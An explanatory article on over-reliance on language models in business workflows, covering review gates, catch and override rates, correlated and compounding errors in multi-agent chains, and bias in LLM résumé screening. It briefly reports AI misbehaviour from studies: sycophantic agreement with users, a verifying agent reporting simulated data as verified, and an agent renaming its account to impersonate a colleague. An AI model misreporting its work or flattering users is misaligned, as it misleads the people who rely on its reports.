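# Over-reliance on language models in business workflows, and what effective human oversight requires

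## What do over-reliance and human oversight mean?

Over-reliance on a large language model (LLM) means accepting its output, or delegating a task to it, when it is not reliable enough to justify doing so. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, scores or actions in response to instructions. Businesses use LLMs to draft letters, summarise files, rank job applicants and answer customers, and many assign an employee to check the output. Human oversight means this checking, together with the power to stop or change the result.

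Suppose a customer tells her household insurer that a hose behind the washing machine burst and ruined the kitchen floor, and she uploads photographs and a plumber's note. An LLM summarises the file, compares it with the policy and drafts a letter that accepts or refuses the claim. A claims handler reads the draft and either edits it or clicks "approve" before the letter goes out. This is a workflow, a repeated business process in which the output of one step becomes the input of the next. The handler's click is a review gate, a point where work stops until someone has completed a check. The insurer has a human in the loop because nothing takes effect until the handler acts, but that doesn't guarantee that the handler would notice a bad letter.

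The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in early May 2026, as did 37% of those with 250 or more employees. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, Tran (2026) gives the Bureau's figure for the end of July as 22%, and cautions that it counts older technology such as voice recognition as AI. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). However, about 600 of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more.

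### How a fluent draft can be wrong

An LLM writes by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over and over. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, adds one token to the end, and repeats. Training adjusts the probabilities until the output resembles the training text, and further training pushes it towards answers that human raters prefer. No step checks whether a sentence is true. The insurer can include the policy document in the instructions, which helps, but the letter still comes from prediction, and an invented clause number reads as smoothly as a real one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, so training can favour certainty over accuracy.

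The resulting faults differ in what a reviewer would have to check to find them. If the letter makes a factual error, such as giving the customer's excess as £500 when it is £250 in the policy, the handler can find it by opening the policy. An omission is harder to find. Suppose the summary leaves out the plumber's remark that the hose failed suddenly, and the letter refuses the claim as a slow leak. Every statement in the summary may be true, so the handler has to read the original file to find the gap, which is the work the insurer adopted the summary to avoid.

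Output can be inconsistent between runs because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The same file can yield an acceptance on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, and the handler sees only one of them. Bias here means a systematic difference in how the model's output treats different groups, such as more refusals for customers who write in imperfect English. Each refusal may look defensible by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares outcomes over hundreds of claims, so a handler who reads every letter carefully can still miss it.

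### The four outcomes of reliance

For any one draft there are four possibilities.

| | The draft is correct | The draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The handler accepts it | A right decision, quickly | A wrong decision goes out |
| The handler rejects it | A right decision lost or delayed | The handler stops the error |

Two rates summarise how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Researchers have measured both in experiments. Neither rate means much alone, because a handler who rewrote every letter from scratch would let nothing through unexamined, but the insurer would gain nothing from the model.

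Some invented numbers make the trade-off plain. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong. The handler catches 40 of those, a catch rate of 80%, but she also spoils 10% of the 950 good ones, which is 95 letters. After review 105 wrong letters go out, about twice as many as if nobody had looked. In general, if $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false override rate, the share of wrong letters after review is

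$$e(1-c) + f(1-e)$$

and review reduces the number of errors only when $ce > f(1-e)$. With 5% of drafts wrong and a catch rate of 80%, the handler's false override rate has to stay below about 4.2%. This counts all errors as equal, which they seldom are. A family with a wrongly refused claim loses a kitchen floor, while an overpayment of £30 hardly matters to the insurer, and a firm may sensibly put up with a good many needless changes to prevent a few grave mistakes.

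Under-reliance is harmful too. People can spoil good drafts, and they may stop using a system that would have helped them. Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors and overconfidence in one's own ability among the causes of under-reliance.

Researchers usually count over-reliance as cases where a person accepted a wrong output. This makes it measurable, but does not quite match the idea of relying on a model more than its reliability warrants. If a model errs once in ten thousand routine letters, approving the bad one after a reasonable check may just be bad luck. But a handler who approves everything from a model that errs one time in five is over-relying, even on days when the drafts happen to be right. The second case is more worrying for a business because its error counts may look fine until the mix of claims changes.

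Over-reliance is also a behavior that can occur however people feel about the system, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust. Time pressure and workload can also cause it. A handler who thinks poorly of the model may still approve its letters near the end of the day because thirty more are waiting.

### Automation bias and complacency

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, had terms for over-reliance well before LLMs. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called it "misuse" and distinguished it from "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have been useful. They wrote that misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Later research tended to study these two problems separately, as complacency and automation bias.

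Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgement. The handler shows it when she reads the plumber's note, believes the leak was sudden, and still approves a draft refusing the claim. Complacency is a decline in attention. After three hundred sound drafts, she no longer opens the plumber's note. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single attention-based model to explain them. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most claims departments work under these conditions, because the person approving drafts also answers the telephone.

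The mistakes take two forms. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system didn't prompt them to. "Omission" here refers to the person's failure to act, not to something missing from the model's text, though missing text can cause that failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined what happens the first time automation fails after people have repeatedly seen it work. They compared wrong advice, which they link to automation bias, with missing advice, which they link to complacency.

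Both kinds of failure can occur at the insurer. A mistaken refusal is wrong advice, but the handler can read the letter and disagree with it. If the model is also supposed to mark suspicious claims for investigation and misses one, her screen looks the same as it would for an honest claim. If her review only covers whether the letter is all right, she has no particular reason to look for what the model missed.

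### What language models add

Much of the earlier research on reliance used systems that chose one answer from a short list, such as a diagnosis or a yes or no. An LLM writes paragraphs, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways this changes the problem.

The simplest problem is that a text can be partly correct. Suppose a letter contains ten statements, two of them false, and the handler corrects one. She caught half the errors if the firm counts statements, but none if it counts letters, since the customer still receives a letter with a false statement in it. The table of four outcomes works only after someone has chosen which unit to count, and two firms with the same reviewers could report very different catch rates because they chose different units.

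Sycophancy, the tendency of a model's output to agree with the user, is a different problem. A handler who is unsure about the leak might type, "This looks gradual to me, is that right?" The reply may well confirm her view and supply reasons for it. This looks like a second opinion, but its content came largely from her own question. Older decision aids generally did not have this problem, because the operator could not tell them what answer she expected.

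Language models also attempt a wide range of tasks. A model that summarises a file well will estimate depreciation or interpret an exclusion clause in equally assured prose, though it may be much worse at those tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to use a model's successes in one area to predict its failures in another. The model's wording is a poor guide to where it will fail, since current models do not reliably express uncertainty.

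These features also upset the standard ways of measuring reliance. In the usual experiment a person gives an answer, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. Researchers count how often people switch, or they compute the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the whole gap:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

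A handler who puts the damage at £1,000, sees a model estimate of £2,000 and settles on £1,750 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. The first answer is needed because a handler who agrees with the model might have reached the same figure alone. But in the insurer's workflow, the draft is already on the screen when she opens the file, so she never forms a first answer. If she then revises the wording with the model over several exchanges, nobody can tell afterwards which judgements were hers.

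Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking instead at whether the person who relied on the model achieved what she set out to do. That works for advice and creative writing, where there is no correct answer to check against. It works less well for insurance claims, because some customers who are wrongly refused do not appeal, and an unchallenged refusal looks like a success in the insurer's records. When the policy and the claim file determine the right answer, it is better to check a sample of decisions against them.

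Their position paper addresses the objection that over-reliance on LLMs may be neither common nor serious, given how little field evidence there is. They answer that suitable measures do not yet exist, and that waiting for proof would be unwise when the harm develops slowly, as when staff lose skills. This explains why evidence might be missing, but it does not replace that evidence. The case for concern about business review rests more on experiments that count the errors reviewers catch.

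Better models won't necessarily solve the problem of over-reliance. They produce fewer bad letters, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors become more convincing and harder to spot. A more accurate model also leaves a human checker much less room for her own mistakes. If only 0.5% of drafts are wrong and the handler still catches 80% of them, she introduces more errors than she fixes once she wrongly changes more than 0.4% of the correct drafts.

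### In the loop, on the loop, and whether it works

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, the insurer could drop the approval click and let the model send letters while the handler watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong.

Cognizant, an IT services company, uses both arrangements for its internal AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, explains them in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. With a human in the loop, a person must approve any transaction the agent initiates. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds and the system alerts a person to unusual transactions, sometimes because a second agent has flagged them. Cognizant is moving towards the second arrangement as its trust in the agents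 grows. Hodjat gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show how well either arrangement works.

Flagging limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. If the system flags 60% of the wrong transactions and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, the overall catch rate is 48%. Even if she corrected every flagged error, the rate would be only 60%. This limit is likely to matter more as the use of agents spreads. Tinkoff and colleagues report that, among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, the share scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

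A reviewer can be in the loop without being effective. Nominal oversight is review that is formally in place but has little chance of detecting or correcting a failure. Effective oversight is review by a person who can detect failures at a useful rate and change the outcome. A handler with ninety seconds per letter and no access to the plumber's note is in the loop but provides only nominal oversight. A colleague on the loop who sees well-chosen alerts, can open the whole file and can halt a batch of letters may provide effective oversight if she acts before the letters cause harm.

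Companies often define only the reviewer's position in the process. The consultant Dan Leiva told TechTarget that firms use "human-in-the-loop" much as they say "sign this form", without giving the person the authority to object. He recommends naming someone responsible for the decision and letting that person stop the process without penalty. This is one adviser's opinion, but a catch rate measured in a laboratory would not reveal the failure he describes. For example, a handler may recognise a wrongful refusal and still approve it if every escalation counts against her daily target.

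Surveys of who makes decisions are therefore hard to interpret. The Brussels Times article *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reported on a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized companies about AI and other automated management tools. The companies described 2% of decisions as fully automated, and most said that people still decide. An insurer whose handlers approve every draft without reading it could also truthfully say that people decide.

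## How does one model error become many?

If handlers approve every draft, the model's error rate becomes the insurer's error rate. Even a low rate can produce many errors when a firm repeats the same task over thousands of cases. A single fault, such as a badly worded instruction, can also cause errors in many cases at once. In a workflow with several steps, later steps can build on an earlier mistake.

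### Repetition over many cases

Suppose a company receives 50,000 supplier invoices a month, and an LLM enters the amount, account code and payment date for each. If it gets 1% of the invoices wrong, the company should expect 500 errors a month. Reviewers who caught 80% of these would still leave 100 in the accounts, even if they introduced no new ones.

Clerks with the same error rate would also make 500 mistakes, but a model makes it cheaper to process more invoices. A company that used to code only its larger invoices in detail may now have the model code all of them, and the number of errors rises in proportion even though accuracy hasn't changed.

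### Errors that share a cause

The figure of 500 is an average over many months. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one invoice has no connection with a mistake on any other, the monthly count stays close to that average. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

$$\sqrt{Ne(1-e)} = \sqrt{50{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 22$$

where $N$ is the number of invoices and $e$ the error rate. Nineteen months in twenty would bring between about 455 and 545 errors.

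When one model handles all of a company's invoices under one set of instructions, a single fault can affect many of them. If a large supplier changes its layout and the model starts to read the net amount as the total, it may get every invoice from that supplier wrong. An update to the model or an edit to the prompt can cause similar errors across the whole company. These are correlated errors, which occur together because they share a cause. Clerks also repeat mistakes, but ten clerks are unlikely to all start making the same one at the same time.

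The correlation $\rho$ between two invoices is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When every pair of invoices has the same correlation, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{Ne(1-e)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the standard deviation is about 498 wrong invoices, more than twenty times the earlier figure. This is a weak correlation, since one wrong invoice raises the chance that another is wrong only from 1% to about 2%. The effect is large because 50,000 invoices form about 1.25 billion pairs, and each pair adds a little to the spread. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives a similar result for the steps of one long task, where the contribution of correlation grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

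The average is still 500 errors a month, but few months are close to it. A common model lets the underlying error rate vary from month to month according to a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. In this model, half of all months have fewer than about 350 errors, one in ten has fewer than 50, and one in twenty has more than 1,500.

Suppose a manager checks 100 invoices from March and finds no errors. With a steady error rate of 1%, a sample of that size would be clean 37% of the time. With the correlated errors above, it would be clean in about half of all months. A clean sample is some evidence that March went well, but not much evidence about April, when a supplier may change its invoice layout.

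Checking more invoices from March adds little evidence about the long-run error rate. A sample of $n$ invoices from one month gives only as much evidence about that rate as $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent invoices, where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same month. If $\rho$ is 0.01, even all 50,000 March invoices are equivalent to only about 100 independent ones. If a reviewer can check 200 invoices in total, taking them all from March is equivalent to checking about 67 independent ones, while taking 20 from each of ten months is equivalent to about 168, provided errors in different months are unrelated. The correlation of 0.01 is only an illustration. A company can estimate its own by comparing how much its error count varies between months with the variation expected if errors were independent, which in this example is a standard deviation of about 22.

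Errors that share a cause are easier to correct once somebody finds it. If the manager traces one wrong amount to a supplier's new invoice layout, she can pull all of that supplier's invoices and correct them. She would have to find five hundred unrelated errors one by one.

An error in a source that LLM agents share can do much more damage than an error that only one of them receives. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, built groups of agents that passed messages to one another and answered questions from Wikipedia passages. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple chain, a debate and a vote. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when they planted an error in the input all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when they gave the error to only one agent.

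Part of this gap exists because more agents received the error, but the same thing happens when a firm gives several agents the same faulty price list. The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs, yet it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained factual errors. The tests used trivia questions, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to business tasks such as processing invoices. Still, a company that tests each agent separately would miss the larger of the two losses.

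Running the same model again is also a weak safeguard, because its errors tend to repeat. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Earlier analysts of those data had found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So if the model gets an invoice wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, and two matching answers are weaker evidence than they would be from independent attempts. Using another vendor's model helps only if that model fails on different invoices.

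### Errors that pass from step to step

An invoice workflow may have many steps. The model extracts the amount, matches it to a purchase order, chooses a tax code, drafts a query to the supplier, and so on. Suppose there are 20 steps, each correct 98% of the time, and one uncorrected error anywhere ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that everything goes right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

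If a check at each step corrects half of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance that all 20 steps succeed rises to $0.99^{20}$, about 82%. In general, the chance of success is $(1-p(1-c))^m$, where $p$ is the error rate per step, $m$ is the number of steps and $c$ is the share of errors corrected at the step where they occur.

| Number of steps | 98% correct, no correction | 98% correct, half of errors corrected |
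|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |

The calculation without error correction appears often in writing about agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells agent software, uses it to show that 99% accuracy per step leaves a 36.6% chance of success after 100 steps. The paper states that it assumes independent errors, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

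Suppose instead that the same 2% of invoices go wrong at all 20 steps because they are illegible scans. Each step is still 98% accurate, but 98% of invoices now come through the whole workflow correctly. At the other extreme, if no invoice has more than one error, the 20 steps introduce errors into 40% of invoices. With 98% accuracy at each step, the share of correct invoices can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Correlation between errors can make the monthly error count more erratic and also make the workflow more reliable.

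The formula also ignores what happens after a mistake. A later step may repair it, or build on it and make things worse.

### How well the formula fits real chains

Narasimhan (2026) applies the same arithmetic in *Less Is More*, where four tool calls, each 90% accurate, all succeed about 66% of the time. The paper compares three ways for a model to answer plain-language questions about software code. With the Qwen 72B model, an agent that worked in several steps matched the correct result in 25% of trials, compared with 43% when the model wrote a single query directly and 58% when it filled in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query. The agent's lower score is consistent with compounding errors, but some of the loss may come from the final write-up, because the agent described its findings in words and Narasimhan compared that text with the raw output of a reference query.

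*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports a closer test, in which 19 models made a series of edits to real documents from 52 fields of work, each followed by its reverse. In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Each edit ran in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so errors could carry forward only through the document.

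After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The table compares the measured scores of five models with the scores expected if losses had kept compounding at the rate of the first two edits.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | Multiplication predicts after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
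| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All five did better than the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because the score measures how much of a document survives, not the chance that it is entirely correct. Later errors may also land on passages already damaged, and the edits repeat once a document's list runs out. In the last two rows, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after twenty, so a buyer could not have told from a short trial which was safer for a long workflow.

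Results depended heavily on the kind of document. Most models handled Python code almost without loss, but even the best model reached the 98% threshold Laban and colleagues set for "ready" in only 11 of the 52 fields. Company earnings statements were among the harder documents. A careful business would check the files between edits, but nobody did so in the study. The models also had to write out whole files again, though four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average when the researchers gave them basic tools for editing files and running code.

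Researchers have also tested whether errors compound with the length of a task rather than the number of steps. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each further minute of work, timed by how long a human would take. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If the chance of failing per minute were the same for every task, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

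Ord later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the success curve can't establish this. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain, so failures become rarer overall even if the hazard doesn't fall within any single task. Zhao also analyzed repeated attempts at the same task, which are more informative. The results count against a constant or falling hazard for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. It is still unsettled whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

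### Recovery and repetition of early mistakes

There is some evidence that newer models recover better from mistakes. METR researchers read a few dozen failed runs each from GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model more often adapted to its mistakes instead of repeating an action that had already failed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier errors remain in the text it is working from and make further errors more likely. A manual review of failed runs found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures are estimates, because judging which step was wrong is partly subjective.

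*Position* (2026), which argues that the safety of agent groups depends on the connections between agents, reports that large models in sequence came to agree almost completely and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. This is compatible with METR's observation, because a failed command produces an error message the model can react to, but a confident sentence from an earlier agent gives no such signal. In the invoice workflow, accounting software may reject a supplier number that doesn't exist, but nothing rejects a wrong amount that looks plausible.

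Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed plausible but false numbers through a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency without seeing the filings. All four ran on gpt-4o-mini. After the first stage, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors across 140 questions, mostly by shifting amounts up or down by 15–40%. In their example, Boeing's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the writer attributes it to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the well-argued paragraph.

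GPT-4o, judging without the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of the errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. A simple program that compared numbers with the reference data caught 91.9% after the first stage and 67.1% after the last. In the final text, 23.7% of the errors escaped both checks. Detection rates fell mostly when the analyst and the writer transformed the figures, and changed little at the reviewer's stage.

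A second experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash measured how many planted errors reached the final report. Without any checks, 60.7% did. The rest disappeared along the way, often because the writer left the figure out, though a growth rate calculated from the wrong figure may still remain. With a check after every handoff, 16.2% reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking earlier, because the final check was designed to detect errors but not correct them.

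The results also show that the successive checks were not independent. The check after the first stage detected 75.4% of the errors, the next 51.7% and the last 10.7%. Independent checks with those rates would have caught about 89% in total. These caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone, because the later checks mostly found the same errors. A single cause, such as a number in a format the program fails to match, can make every check miss an error. A company that multiplies the miss rates of its review stages will overestimate its protection in the same way.

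The planted errors were large, and the checking program had reference answers that a company often lacks. Financial filings also contain exact numbers to compare with, unlike a summary of a customer's complaint. The detection rates probably don't carry over to such work, but checkable figures probably turn into hard-to-check prose there too.

### How much depends on the opening step

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repairs more directly. The study tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, executor and critic on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and general exam subjects. In a simple version, each model saw the question and the previous answer, then gave its own. In a structured version, the models passed on their work in a set format and the system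 recorded each model's answer.

Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure, but his counts for the 263 exam questions, with the structured handoff, are more mixed. As planner, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers across two combinations of models, but only 84 final answers were wrong, so later models must have corrected at least 129 of its mistakes. Gemini, as planner, gave 58 wrong answers across three combinations, and 57 final answers were wrong. Either almost all of Gemini's few errors remained, or later models made about as many new mistakes as they corrected.

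Barrak's rule for assigning blame also favours his conclusion. The "planner" proposes a complete answer, not only a plan. When all three models are wrong, Barrak blames the planner, even though either of the other two could have produced the right answer.

He also reports how often each model repaired or spoiled the previous answer. The best executor, Claude, repaired 10.0% and spoiled 0.25%. As critics, the three models repaired between 2.7% and 5.2% and spoiled between 0.25% and 1.9%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are shares of wrong answers or of all answers, though the 129 repairs fit all answers better. Either way, a second model introduces some errors while fixing others.

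Whether a chain amplifies errors also depends on how the same model does alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an amplification factor as the error rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent. GPT-4o was weak on the exam questions, getting 56.3% wrong alone, and a simple chain of three copies lowered that to 42.6%, a factor of 0.76. Gemini was strong on the logic questions, getting 15.6% wrong alone, and the chain raised that to 18.7%, a factor of 1.2. Barrak writes that unstructured pipelines degrade performance, which fits the Gemini result but not the GPT-4o one. These were multiple-choice questions, so a later model could correct an error by choosing another letter, which is far less work than correcting a false premise that runs through a ten-page report.

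Longer, more open-ended tasks leave more room for an early mistake to persist. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by several multi-agent systems and identify where the error that led to each failure had entered. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions using the web and other tools. Claude placed 34 of the errors in the execution of a step, 24 in planning and 13 in the original brief. Most of the errors in the brief occurred because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task. The remaining errors came later, for example when an agent misread a result.

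By this count, planning accounts for only about a quarter of failures, though the errors tended to come early. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the mistaken information and reused it.

Agents often had enough information to notice the error. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but continued to rely on the false information.

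These figures don't give a recovery rate, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and so excluded any agent that fixed its mistake and succeeded. Claude did the annotation, and in 59% of the runs that allowed the comparison, the step it chose was within one step of the one human labellers had marked as decisive. The tasks ran in test environments without customers or colleagues who might have objected. The study does show that having contrary evidence in the file is not enough to correct an error, because something in the workflow has to use it.

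### When a wrong output enters the records

An error can outlast the chain that produced it, because businesses keep their records. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly summarises the burst hose as a slow leak, and the system saves the summary in the customer's file. Six months later, the customer reports a damp wall. The model drafting the new decision retrieves the file, which now shows a history of gradual leaks. It treats the old summary as a fact about the house, because nothing in the text distinguishes a plumber's observation from an earlier model's mistake. The new letter cites that history, and the system saves the letter too.

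The handler now sees two documents that agree. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and she has no prior reason to favour either answer. If two independent sources agree, they are right about 99% of the time, but if the second copied the first, the figure is still 90%. She ends up more confident than the evidence supports, and careful reading won't correct this unless she can see where each statement came from.

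The document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues shows part of this process, since each new session inherited the damage earlier sessions left in the file. Singh and Pawar warn that an error saved to an agent's long-term memory will reach every later agent that reads it. They didn't test this, but it follows from how such a system works. This spread combines all three mechanisms, because the error enters the record, the record becomes a shared cause, and every later case that uses the record repeats the error. If a wrong payment term in a supplier's record affects 40 invoices a month, it produces 480 errors in a year even if the model reads every invoice perfectly.

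Resetting the model doesn't undo these changes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Clearing the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Similarly, when a handler at the insurer corrects the first summary, the second letter still mentions a history of leaks.

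## How does a model's bias spread across applicants and employers?

In hiring, the same model error can hurt an applicant at several employers, because people usually apply for several jobs and the employers may screen applications with the same model. If the error is a bias, it harms some groups more than others. It is also hard to notice because no employer sees the others' decisions.

### How an audit isolates bias

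Suppose a model rejects more women than men for a sales job. The model may be biased, but the men may also have had more sales experience. To separate these explanations, researchers make copies of one résumé and change only the name or another sign of the applicant's group, such as an award from an association of women engineers. If the copies score differently over many trials, the changed detail must have caused the difference.

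Economists tested human employers in this way long before LLMs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. The method suits models well because a researcher can run thousands of pairs and swap the order of the résumés to cancel any advantage from coming first.

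Such an audit measures only the effect of the signal. If a model marks applicants down for career breaks, it may reject more women, but changing the name from Peter to Anna wouldn't alter the score. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing real outcomes.

In an early audit in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested language models that turned each text into a list of numbers and ranked résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of the job description. According to Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the models favored résumés with white-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests, and the bias was greatest against Black men.

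### Why audits disagree about the direction of bias

Later audits have found different patterns of bias. An and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Webster reports that several of these models scored women higher but Black men lower. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between equally qualified candidates and found that the models chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found lower scores for women and for non-white candidates when the job advertisement used certain kinds of language.

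Some of the disagreement comes from how developers train the models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Before post-training, Gemma 3 chose Black candidates 7.1 percentage points less often than white candidates. Afterwards, the gap was 0.2 points. Granite 4 went from choosing Black candidates 6.5 points less often to 1.0 point more often. Castleman and colleagues suspect that attempts to remove bias have overcorrected in some models. That can't be a general explanation, because the other eight models in *Monocultural Biases* showed almost no average shift on race.

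The way an audit signals group membership also affects its results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote the candidate's gender or race into the profile as a label, and in a follow-up test that label was the main cause of the differences. Few real résumés carry such a label. Castleman and colleagues compared names with explicit signals, such as awards from a demographic association. The explicit signals generally made models more likely to pick one of two equal candidates when they should have declined to choose.

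A model's bias can vary with the job and how it is advertised. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models on job advertisements with competitive wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and supportive wording, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women scored lower under the competitive wording, and the supportive wording partly reversed this. The main comparison also changed the job titles, for example from regional director to patient care coordinator, so it can't separate the effect of wording from that of occupation. For race, they kept the titles the same and changed only the descriptions, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. Castleman and colleagues found that the gaps between groups shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

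A name can sway a decision more easily when little else separates the candidates. Castleman and colleagues found similar error rates across groups when one candidate was clearly better qualified. They also tested equally qualified candidates, with race and gender signalled explicitly and the models free to decline to choose. In those tests, the models wrongly favoured white men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 24% on average. The harm depends on how many real decisions are close, and for popular jobs that is probably a large share.

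An employer therefore can't infer much from an audit of another model, or of the same model with different instructions. It has to test the model, prompt and advertisements it uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### Whether the screening works at all

Webster audited eight AI platforms for both bias and competence, and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. Their scores were similar across groups because they gave everyone similar scores. An audit that only compares scores across groups would miss this problem, since it would pass even a program that gives every applicant seven out of ten.

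To measure competence, a researcher needs to know which candidate is better. Castleman and colleagues started from 186 job descriptions and had two LLMs write résumés that met every requirement. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. In each resulting pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so a recruiter should prefer that candidate. The models being tested could pick either candidate or decline to choose. The ranges in the table show results for résumés written by the two LLMs.

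| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
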